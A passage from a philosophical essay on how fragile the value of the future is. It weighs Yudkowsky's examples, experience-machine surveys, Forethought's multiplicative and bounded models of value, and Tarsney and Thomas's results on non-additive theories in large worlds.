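The examples combine two claims. The first is that a future lacking any one of variety, contact with reality or experience would be nearly worthless. The second is that a powerful mind that didn't care about one of these things would create such a future. This second claim is about how minds pursue goals rather than about the value of wholes, and most of the essay's reasoning supports it. For instance, Yudkowsky explains why we shouldn't expect every intelligent mind to dislike repetition as humans do. He supports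 the first claim mainly with the examples themselves.

That first claim can't be true if a future is made of separate goods whose values add up. If none of the goods has negative value, at most one of them can account for more than half of the total. But Yudkowsky needs at least two things that would each take away nearly all of the value if lost. He can't get this from superior goods either, because two goods can't each be superior to the other. His view requires something like Moore's enjoyment of beauty, in which pleasure and awareness are both indispensable.

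The claim is also very demanding. If leaving out one element removes 99% of a future's value, then a 2% chance of the complete future, with a 98% chance of extinction, is better than the certainty of the flawed future.

### A wrong telephone number

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) restates his view with an analogy. If you dial nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly, you won't reach someone who is 90% similar to him. Similarly, goals that are 90% right need not produce 90% of the value.

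The phone number analogy is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a future with nine of ten human values must be nearly as good as one with all ten. A small omission from a description can make a huge difference to the result. But it doesn't follow that value works like a phone number. In a ten-figure map reference, a mistake in the last digit puts a walker a few metres from the right spot, while a mistake in the first may put them in the wrong town. We still have to find out whether a good future is more like a phone number or a map reference.

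The phone number analogy also fits Yudkowsky's own view badly in two respects. Every digit of a phone number is essential, whereas he thinks only some values are. And a wrong number usually reaches somebody, and talking to them may be just as good as talking to the person you meant to call. The analogy is about how closely a result matches one target, but Yudkowsky would be happy with a future of beings very unlike us, so failing to match a target can't be enough to make a future worthless.

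### The same moment for ever

The mind in the first example never gets bored, so boredom can't make its later experiences less pleasant. The example therefore isolates the value of variety better than Chisholm's two paintings, where boredom probably explains part of the preference for variety. But the value lost without variety seemed fairly small in Chisholm's case, and Yudkowsky's argument requires an enormous loss.

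Both judgements could be right. Suppose an experience is worth 1 the first time, and each repetition adds 90% as much value as the one before.

| Number of experiences | Total if all are different | Total if all are the same | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 5% |
| 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.999% |

Someone who thinks a second identical painting is only slightly less valuable than the first can therefore agree with Yudkowsky about endless repetition. The loss becomes nearly total because the value of repetition approaches a limit, as the value of the oyster's life does on Broad's formula, while the value of different experiences keeps growing. If the value of different experiences also had a limit of, say, 40, the loss would never exceed 75%.

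A hedonist will reject the 90%, because each replay feels as good as the first and so is worth just as much. On this view, a future made up entirely of the best possible experience is the best possible future, and replacing one replay with something new but slightly less pleasant would make it worse. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith mentions friends whose ethics would allow endless repetition or permanent life in a simulation, though he adds that his social circles are unusual.

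The hedonist might also point out that, by Yudkowsky's own account, evolution gave humans their particular form of boredom. Perhaps boredom just kept our ancestors exploring, and we have mistaken it for an insight into what is good. This argument doesn't help hedonism much, because if an evolutionary origin discredits our concern for variety, it should also discredit our concern for pleasure, which evolution gave us too.

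There is a better reason to doubt the 90%. Suppose that a million people each feel the same joy once, and that none of them knows about the others. By the table's numbers, their joys are worth only 10 altogether, and the last person's joy adds almost nothing, although it feels as good as the first person's. That is very hard to believe. McTaggart, who added up the values of conscious beings separately, would have counted every joy in full. Repetition seems to matter more within a single mind, and Yudkowsky's example has only one. MIRI's version is about a whole alien species, which makes the near-total loss less plausible.

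The example also takes away much more than variety. One experience, however perfect, has no room for a friendship that deepens over decades or a skill that takes years to learn. To remove only the variety, we could imagine a civilisation that lives through ten thousand years of rich and varied history, forgets everything, and then repeats exactly the same history forever. This future is strange and perhaps disappointing, but few people would give it up for a 2% chance of endless novelty and a 98% chance of extinction. Much of what seems terrible about the original example must come from how little a single experience can contain.

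The experiment closest to Yudkowsky's example is in Inglis's *The Universal pure pleasure machine* (2021). Participants at a Chinese university imagined a world in which machines give every sentient being a constant high, like that of heroin, with no virtual world to explore. Only 5.3% said this was a good future that we should desire to achieve, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

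Inglis concludes that most people reject hedonism. The result suggests that few people want such a future, but it doesn't show how bad they think it is. Participants could have said no because they hoped for something better, or because the comparison with heroin disgusted them. The question also left out extinction, so someone who answered no could think that the future would keep half its value, or none.

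### Discoveries that never happened

Yudkowsky objects that the mind's achievements in his second example aren't real, and that its future is also repetitive, because it only feels as if it is meeting something new. To examine contact with reality separately from repetition, we should suppose that the mind's illusions do differ from one another.

The mind is then much like the person Moore imagined, who admires scenery and company that he wrongly believes are real. Moore judged that person's universe greatly inferior but did not call it worthless. Knowing something, loving someone and helping a friend all require contact with reality, but pleasure doesn't. If the pleasure is worth 30 and these other goods are together worth 70, losing contact with reality removes 70% of the value. For the loss to be 99%, the pleasure would have to be worth only 1 out of the total of 100.

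In his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick tested how much people care about reality by imagining a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. You would be floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and you wouldn't know that the experiences were false. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, and many philosophers took this as a decisive objection to hedonism.

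He was right about the refusals. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the scenario to first-year students, and 66 of 79 preferred reality. But people can refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with the value of reality. About a third of those who refused ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down, and some mentioned their responsibilities to other people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2018 study by Guido Löhr found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality also ignored part of the story, compared with 39% of the non-philosophers who did.

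In another experiment, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that greatly improves how people feel but leaves their view of the world unchanged. 53% chose the pill, compared with 29% who chose the machine. Nearly half still refused the pill, even though it wouldn't have cut them off from reality, so people may also dislike feelings that don't suit their situation.

### Leaving the machine

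A more general worry is that people may prefer the life they already have. To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario in 2010. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's version, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks if you would like to leave it.

De Brigard gave several versions to groups of 24 students. When the life outside was in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did. When students were told only that the life outside was not at all like the one they had known, 59% stayed.

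The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the 13% who chose reality in one of these versions with the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine. But that 13% was three of the 24 students in the prison version, and it is unsurprising that people would rather not go to prison. The Monaco version is better evidence that people are attached to the life they know, since half of the 24 students turned down both reality and great wealth. Even so, that is only 12 people, and leaving the machine would also have meant losing everyone they knew.

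Weijers tried to design a scenario that favoured neither option. A stranger named Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and must now choose one for good. Life in the machine would be much more enjoyable. Weijers told participants to ignore the effects on other people and say what would be best for Boris. Just over half of the 77 students chose the machine.

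In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) breaks down the difference of about 40 percentage points between this result and that for Nozick's scenario. Removing irrelevant details accounts for 16 points, deciding for a stranger for 12, and dividing Boris's past equally for 12.

The talk also describes two newer surveys of American adults. In the first, 42% of 140 people said it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine, even though they would never again meet a real person. In the second, the scenario added that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68% of 101 people accepted. So a large part of what people value about reality seems to be the particular people in it.

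Rowland (2017) objects in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that Boris's choice isn't a fair test of hedonism, because the machine offers him more pleasure. Someone might value contact with reality but think this much pleasure outweighs it. When Rowland made the two lives equally enjoyable, 73 of 81 people chose the real one.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this study seriously flawed because participants couldn't answer that the lives were equally good. That seems too harsh, since Rowland also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The encyclopedia's more important criticism here is that if people give up nothing by choosing the real life, even a slight suspicion that reality matters is enough reason to choose it. Rowland's result therefore shows that most people give reality some weight, but that weight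 could be very small.

### How much is reality worth?

The unequal choices are better evidence of the size of the loss. If losing contact with reality removed 99% of the value of a life, the machine would have to make Boris's life a hundred times better in other respects to be worth choosing. Weijers described the experiences in the machine as "vastly more enjoyable", but few of the students who recommended it are likely to have imagined anything like a hundredfold improvement. They probably thought of reality as one good among others. The students who chose the real life may have thought the loss was enormous, or only slightly larger than the gain in pleasure.

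In his chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard draws a more radical conclusion from the experiments. He again attributes people's reluctance to plug in to their attachment to the life they know, and also to their aversion to risk. He adds that people find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life. This is weak evidence that reality doesn't matter, because the other users are real people. It fits better with the newer surveys, in which being cut off from family and friends mattered so much.

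None of these experiments compared life in a machine with no life at all, as a test of Yudkowsky's claim would need to. Rowland's scenario comes close, because Boris will die unless he chooses one of the two lives, but participants could not recommend that he refuse both. If the only options had been the machine and death, it is hard to imagine many participants telling him to die. To agree with Yudkowsky, they would have to think that a 98% risk of death was worth taking for a chance at a real life.

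Yudkowsky's example does go further than Nozick's in one way. If one person plugs into Nozick's machine, other people still make real discoveries and love real people, but in Yudkowsky's future nobody does. The surveys can't show how much worse this would be, because their questions were only about what was best for one person.

### Nobody there

The third example is the most convincing. If Sidgwick and McTaggart were right that nothing is good without consciousness, a future of unconscious machines making discoveries would lose 100% of its value and be no better than extinction. Even Moore gave unseen beauty only negligible value compared with the consciousness of beauty. Carlsmith knows some people who see a weaker connection between consciousness and moral importance, but he calls their view more fringe.

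Still, other goods depend on experience. Without it there is no pleasure, no enjoyment of beauty and no felt affection. Similarly, electricity may be a single item in a household's budget, but the lights, the oven and the heating all stop working without it. One missing thing can therefore remove nearly all the value of a future if almost every other good depends on it. Variety doesn't seem to have that role, because a perfect afternoon can still be enjoyable the second time. Contact with reality is somewhere in between, since love and knowledge depend on it but pleasure doesn't.

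### Slightly different values

Carlsmith distinguishes Yudkowsky's claim about losing one of several values from a broader lesson that people often take from Yudkowsky's work. According to the broader lesson, any slight error in a set of values leads to a worthless future if something powerful enough pursues those values to the extreme. Yudkowsky sometimes suggests this too, and has written that if we had an exact description of worthwhile happiness and began to alter it, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly.

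The best argument Carlsmith has found for the broader version is known as "extremal Goodhart". Suppose that two ways of scoring outcomes, one right and one slightly wrong, agree about all the familiar cases. A very powerful mind searches far beyond those cases for the outcome that scores highest on the wrong scale. The two scales may no longer agree there, so we can't infer the outcome's score on the right scale from its top score on the wrong one. We should then expect the outcome to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth nothing.

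Carlsmith replies that we would need to know much more about when and why the two scales diverge. This version is also mainly about what powerful minds would do. In a later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he takes some comfort from how well current AI systems behave in unfamiliar situations.

His main worry is that the argument proves too much, because human beings also have slightly different values. Two hedonists with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would each have to regard the other's ideal future as worthless. You might even have to distrust yourself after reading a book that changed your values a little. The economist Robin Hanson raises a related doubt when he asks whether future humans will also have values very different from ours. Carlsmith thinks that many people would create a far better future than the argument implies.

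The disagreement among people also affects Yudkowsky's first claim. Suppose Carlsmith's friends thought carefully for years and still considered endless bliss the best possible future. Yudkowsky could say they were mistaken, but he also thinks the standard for judging futures exists only in human brains, and theirs would apparently contain a different standard from his. He would then have to say that such a future is worthless by most people's values rather than by everyone's. Carlsmith points out that nobody has shown that people's values would converge with enough reflection.

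Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, raises a different objection: Yudkowsky's examples remove a value completely. We could just as well call human faces fragile, she writes, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, but a computer that has learned from many pictures of faces makes smaller mistakes. In an earlier post, *But exactly how complex and fragile*, she suggests that a future shaped by slightly wrong values might still be a "wondrous utopia", though not the best one we could have imagined.

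Her comparison with faces is about how AI systems learn, but the difference between removing something and reducing it also matters for the value of futures. In the example of the million experiences, we again suppose that each repetition adds 90% as much value as the one before.

| Number of different experiences | Times each one occurs | Total value | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | none |
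| 500,000 | 2 | 950,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 651,000 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.999% |

Even on an assumption that supports Yudkowsky's view of endless repetition, a future with half as much variety loses only 5% of its value. MIRI's aliens feel much less boredom than humans but may still feel some, so their future could belong in any of the last four rows. MIRI also imagines them devoting *most* of their computing power to replaying one experience. If they used a tenth of it for a varied civilisation instead, and value were proportional to computing power, their future would keep at least a tenth of its value. It would keep more if a civilisation ten times as large were less than ten times as good.

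## A utopia with one moral flaw: the value of the future as a product

Few people would want to live in Yudkowsky's futures, but a future could also have a serious flaw that nobody living in it minds. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), one of Forethought's *Better Futures* essays. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures, bargaining has replaced war, science keeps advancing safely, and very few animals suffer.

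Forethought calls a future "mostly great" if it has more than half the value of the best feasible future, and argues that even the common-sense utopia may fall far short of this. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* admits to a contrary intuition, which strongly favors the utopia over a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction in a few hundred years. The paper concludes that this intuition is mistaken. But since it defines value by such gambles, the intuition is also the most direct evidence we have about what the utopia is worth, and it would take a strong argument to overturn it.

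### Flaws that nobody notices

As part of the argument, Forethought lists mistakes that a rich, free and contented society could make. It might ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural, or consist almost entirely of identical lives, each close to perfect. People might own digital minds as we own software, and give them much worse lives than they could have had. A society might also be wrong about what makes a life good. It could fill the future with blissful "happiness machines" that have no autonomy and never grow. Or it could choose lives full of friendship, achievement and art when only pleasure matters, and so waste resources that could have produced far more pleasure.

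Another possible mistake is to care too little about later generations. Suppose a decision in 2100 would make the next year better by 1 and every year from 2300 worse by 0.5, for a million years. The total loss is about 500,000. But someone in 2100 who gives each successive year 2% less weight than the one before would count the loss as about 0.44, and would approve the decision.

Only some of these futures lack a part that a better future would have. The future of identical lives lacks variety and the future of happiness machines lacks autonomy, but a utopia around a single star may lack nothing except size. Forethought counts its smallness as a flaw too, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. That loss could be enormous, but it follows from simple addition and does not depend on organic unities.

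Moral theories also disagree about the happiness machines, which a hedonist would consider a triumph and someone who values autonomy would consider a disaster. This disagreement is a good reason to worry about choosing the wrong theory, but it doesn't show that the future is fragile according to any one theory.

Forethought also points out that, on most moral views, the present world has terrible flaws. Millions of children die each year from diseases that are easy to prevent, and tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year. So it is plausible that people often overlook severe moral flaws. But Forethought claims only that these flaws remove a significant fraction of the world's potential value, which could be far less than nearly all of it. The suffering of farmed animals is also an added evil rather than a missing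 good, so we can simply subtract it.

### Five random factors

Forethought suggests that one flaw could do so much damage because the value of the future may be the product of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future of clones would then fall far short of the ideal, however happy and free they were.

Forethought's toy model multiplies five factors, each a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The table compares this with two other ways of combining the same numbers.

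| | Average | Fifth root of the product | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean value of a future | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.031 |
| The best quarter of futures start at | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.034 |
| The best 0.1% start at | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Futures worth at least half of that | 69% | 41% | 1.6% |

If we average the factors, more than two-thirds of futures are mostly great, but if we multiply them, fewer than one in 60 are. (The standard in the model is the best 0.1%. By the essay's official standard, the best 0.01%, the figures are 62% and 0.6%.) The random numbers are the same in every column, so the difference comes entirely from the rule for combining them.

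Even agreeing to multiply doesn't settle what proportion of futures are mostly great. In the middle column, taking the fifth root of the product raises that proportion from 1.6% to 41%, although it keeps the ranking of futures the same, as taking logarithms does. The authors' own judgement about gambles on the common-sense utopia counts against the last column.

The model's low values also come mainly from futures that are mediocre in several ways, not from utopias with one flaw. A future that scores 0.5 on every factor is worth only 0.031. If four factors are perfect and only the fifth is random, half of all futures have at least half the maximum value.

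If the value of the future is the product of several factors, a flaw that lowers one factor lowers the total value by the same proportion. Forethought's example has six factors, with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. Raising the 0.03 to 1 would make the product 0.71, so the flaw removes 97% of the value. A flaw that lowered a factor from 1 to 0.7 would remove only 30%. To show that a contented society with too little diversity has lost nearly everything, we would have to show that its score for diversity is close to zero, and we can't learn that from the model.

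Scores between 0 and 1 also can't represent a future worse than extinction. Allowing negative scores wouldn't fix this, because two terrible factors of −0.5 would multiply to 0.25, the same as two mediocre factors of 0.5.

### Wealth and chronic pain

Forethought supports the product rule with two analogies. One is personal wealth, which is distributed roughly as we would expect if many factors multiplied together. People who do well on every factor, including luck, can end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most of them. This is weak evidence, because it concerns how people get rich rather than how good it is to be rich. A second million usually improves a life less than the first, so well-being could vary far less than wealth.

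The other analogy is better. It involves a person whose life is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression. Forethought suggests that this person's well-being may be closer to a typical person's than to that of someone whose life is going well in every way. The Canadian health index supports this to some extent, since the worst levels of pain and emotion each removed well over half the value of perfect health. But a typical life is still worth a lot, so the analogy doesn't support losses of 97%. Chronic pain also makes it harder to work, sleep and see friends, so some of the loss comes from damage to these other goods.

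Forethought also tries to explain why the common-sense utopia seems so good. People often think their lives would be nearly perfect if they had one more thing, then want something else once they get it. If we lived in the utopia, we might likewise notice how much better things could be. This may be true, but people who adapt to good fortune may also undervalue what they have. They would notice room for improvement even if there were very little, so we couldn't judge from their dissatisfaction how much value was missing.

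### Is it worth fixing one factor?

The researcher Carl Shulman argued in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia* that preventing one flaw may gain us little, even if a single flaw can ruin the future. If value depends on a great many factors, the future will still be a failure after we fix one of them. We might raise its value from a ten-billionth to a billionth of the maximum, which is a tiny gain even though it is a tenfold improvement. Shulman thinks there is much more to gain in worlds that would get most things right unless some disaster intervened.

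MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors. In the toy model, making one factor perfect doubles the expected value of the future. With five factors, it rises from about 3% to 6% of the maximum. With 100 factors, it rises only from about 8 × 10⁻³¹ to 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ of the maximum. MacAskill added that we could try to help worlds that have every factor right but one, or try to improve all the factors together.

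The factors may also be correlated, since a society that thinks carefully about digital minds may think carefully about animals and population too. Moorhouse pointed out in the same discussion that stronger correlation can greatly raise the expected value of the future, even if no single factor improves on average. If all five factors always had the same score, the mean of their product would rise from 0.031 to 0.17, and the share of futures that are mostly great would rise from 1.6% to 13%.

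Even if very few possible futures are mostly great, we may still be likely to get one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. After working on these arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. The higher estimate reflects more hope about what people will do, but it doesn't change how good a flawed future would be.

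### Fussy and easygoing views

The product rule is only one theory of value, so Forethought also asks which moral views would count many futures as mostly great. It calls such views "easygoing" and the others "fussy". A view is fussy if, for instance, by its standards fewer than 1% of the futures that might arise without anyone deliberately aiming for the best would be mostly great.

On a linear view, such as total utilitarianism, twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit. A civilisation that fills our galaxy and leaves the rest empty achieves only one part in 20 billion of the possible value. To achieve most of that value, a civilisation must also use its resources in almost exactly the right way. Forethought thinks the best experiences are probably far better than most others, and cites a survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was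 at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If the best use of matter were a computer the size of a sugar cube that produced a brief moment of bliss, a mostly great future would need an enormous number of those computers.

The survey is weak evidence, because an intense experience isn't always a valuable one, and people may remember intensity badly. But the argument from size doesn't depend on it. If value is linear, a single solar system can have only a tiny fraction of the value of the best future, no matter how good life there is. Linear views therefore imply that a minuscule chance of the best future is better than a guarantee of the common-sense utopia, which many people will consider a good reason to reject them.

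We could avoid this by putting an upper limit on value. Suppose the value of *n* inhabited star systems is *n* / (*n* + 1). One excellent star system is then worth 0.5, halfway to the limit of 1, and a second adds only 0.17.

But if the limit applies to the whole universe, we also have to count any aliens. Suppose that 1,000 equally good alien solar systems exist whatever we do. The first human system then adds about 0.000001, and the second adds 99.8% as much as the first. The curve is almost straight over such a small stretch, so one solar system is again worth only a very small share of what humanity could achieve. Forethought thinks the universe probably does contain vast numbers of alien civilisations. If it doesn't, this part of the argument fails.

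Alternatively, the limit could apply only to the difference humanity makes. Forethought objects that, on such views, an option can be better even though it gives the universe worse prospects. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. We could do nothing, or we could add 10 in the first case and subtract 10 in the second. Either way, the universe has an even chance of being worth 0 or 10. But if gains count for less as they get larger and losses don't, doing nothing is better on this view. That could still be true if the other option also added a little value in both cases, and so gave the universe better prospects.

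### One star in 10²²

A view with a limit also needs a rule for combining good and bad things. Forethought compares two:

- **Separate aggregation:** apply the limit to the good things and to the bad things separately, then subtract.
- **Joint aggregation:** subtract the bad things from the good ones first, then apply the limit to the result.

Suppose that humanity settles all of the roughly 10²² stars within reach, and that one part in 10²² of what it creates is bad. The same fraction of the world's wealth today, about $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent, but here it is a whole star system of bad things. If one star system of good things is halfway to the upper limit, and we treat good and bad alike, then one star system of bad things is halfway to the lower limit. The future therefore has at most half of the maximum value.

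The table uses the formula *n* / (*n* + 1) for both good and bad things.

| Bad star systems out of 10²² | Value with separate aggregation | Value with joint aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 |

Separate aggregation is so sensitive to bad things because the value of the good things has almost reached its limit. Another billion good star systems would add practically nothing, while the first bad one still counts in full. If the disvalue of bad things has no limit, as many people think, even fewer bad star systems would be enough to ruin the future.

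Forethought concludes that separate aggregation is fussy, but the example may also be a reason to reject it. Suppose 0.1% of everything in a civilisation is bad. If the civilisation occupies one star system, it is worth about 0.5. If it spreads to a million star systems but is otherwise unchanged, its value falls to about 0.001. It is hard to believe that making an excellent civilisation larger would destroy nearly all its value.

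Joint aggregation avoids this result and is easygoing, but Forethought finds it implausible because of what it calls "scale tipping". If millions of galaxies contain good and bad things that exactly cancel out, the future is no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then bring the total halfway to the limit. Joint aggregation may also favour extinction. If the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best one is good, a chance of about one in 10,000 of the worst cancels out a near-certainty of the best.

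The commenter OscarD proposed a different easygoing view in reply to *How hard to achieve is eutopia*. On this view, the value of a future is the average well-being of its inhabitants multiplied by a function of their number that grows more and more slowly. One happy galaxy among millions that cancel out would hardly change the average, so there would be no scale tipping. MacAskill agreed, and said that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view. But MacAskill objected that it would still have to ignore the rest of the universe to avoid being linear in practice, and would probably favour extinction.

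Some easygoing views avoid the problem of scale tipping, but all those discussed so far have some serious drawback. Linear views and separate aggregation do too, so we may have to divide our confidence among several views. Forethought gives an example with three equally likely views, on which the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 times as much as the best future. The average is 0.53, so the utopia is mostly great.

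Forethought rejects this simple average because it treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally important on every moral view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the simple average, this discovery should have made linear views almost irrelevant to choices between outcomes of a fixed size. Forethought prefers methods that give linear views more weight, but admits that comparing how much is at stake on different moral views is very difficult. Its conclusion that the common-sense utopia falls far short therefore depends on how to average moral theories, which is unsettled.

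### When the background is large

In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove more generally that when the population our choices don't affect (the "background population") is large enough, many theories that reject addition rank our options in nearly the same way as theories that accept it.

Average utilitarianism, which judges a world by the average welfare of everyone in it, is a simple example. Suppose there are 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or leave them as they are and create a trillion new people at 1.5. The averages are 2 and about 1.5, so the first option is better. But if there are also 10 trillion other beings with an average welfare of 0, the averages become about 0.002 and 0.14, and the second option is better.

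We can see why by writing the average in a different way. If a background population of size *Z* has average welfare *c*, and we add *n* people whose total welfare is *T*, the new average is

*c* + (*T* − *cn*) / (*Z* + *n*).

When *Z* is much larger than *n*, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the best option is the one with the highest *T* − *cn*. This is a sum in which each person contributes their welfare minus *c*. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for theories that combine average welfare with population size, and for several theories that value equality.

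One exception ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed proportion less weight than the person ranked just below them. On this theory, adding a person with an excellent life can be so bad that no number of even better lives could make up for it, if enough people are already slightly better off than the new person. Tarsney and Thomas call this the "Snobbish Conclusion" and think it seems crazy.

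Tarsney and Thomas estimate conservatively that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Even after adjusting for smaller brains and shorter lives, these mammals count as much as about 10¹³ people, a thousand times the present human population. That may be enough for the result to apply to choices that affect only people alive today. But if humanity spreads through space and creates digital minds, there could be 10⁵² future lives, far more than all past animals. The result then applies fully only if there are many alien civilisations beyond our reach, which they consider much more speculative.

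Someone who rejects addition could reply that we should ignore the past and distant aliens, and count only the beings our choices might affect. Tarsney and Thomas answer that we would then no longer be trying to make the world as a whole better. Two average utilitarians living at different times could also frustrate each other's plans and produce an outcome both consider worse than one they could have had.

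Their result concerns only theories that judge a world by how many lives it contains at each level of welfare. It therefore affects holism about how lives combine, such as the view that equality makes a population better, but not holism about what makes one life good. If pleasure and knowledge are worth far more together than apart, each person's level of welfare already includes the extra value. The result also does not cover Moore's claims about deserved punishment or the beauty of an unseen world, since these depend on more than levels of welfare.

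So even if the result applies, a future could still lose most of its value when one good disappears from every life, as it could on McTaggart's view. For an average utilitarian, though, the share lost also depends on the average welfare of the background population. Suppose each life is worth 100 with friendship and 30 without it:

- If it is 0, each life's contribution falls from 100 to 30, a loss of 70%.
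- If it is 20, the contribution falls from 80 to 10, a loss of 88%.
- If it is 50, the contribution falls from 50 to −20, so the friendless future is worse than extinction.

It is strange that the welfare of distant aliens should determine what percentage of our future's value depends on friendship. This may be a reason to reject average utilitarianism, but anyone who accepts it can't estimate that percentage without guessing how well off the aliens are.

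### Variety between lives

In *The Saturation View*, MacAskill (2026) presents a newer theory, developed with Tarsney, on which variety between lives matters. It starts from the worry that on many theories the best possible future is a "monoculture" that repeats one ideal kind of life almost everywhere. On the Saturation View, each further life of the same kind adds less value, and the total value any future can achieve has a limit. Tarsney and Thomas's result doesn't cover this theory, because two populations with the same levels of welfare can differ in variety.

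MacAskill doesn't claim that we should simply adopt the theory, and he finds some of its implications for very bad worlds hard to accept. The theory also implies that a joyful life is worth less if someone far away has already lived one just like it, which is as hard to believe as it was in the case of the million people who each feel the same joy. *The Saturation View: Some Responses* softens this by explaining that two identical blissful lives are still much better than one.

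On this theory, a future that repeated one perfect life, as in Yudkowsky's example, could lose nearly all its value if the value of copies declined quickly enough. The common-sense utopia, with its many cultures, would do much better. Whether it would be mostly great depends on how much of the possible variety a hundred billion people at a time could cover.
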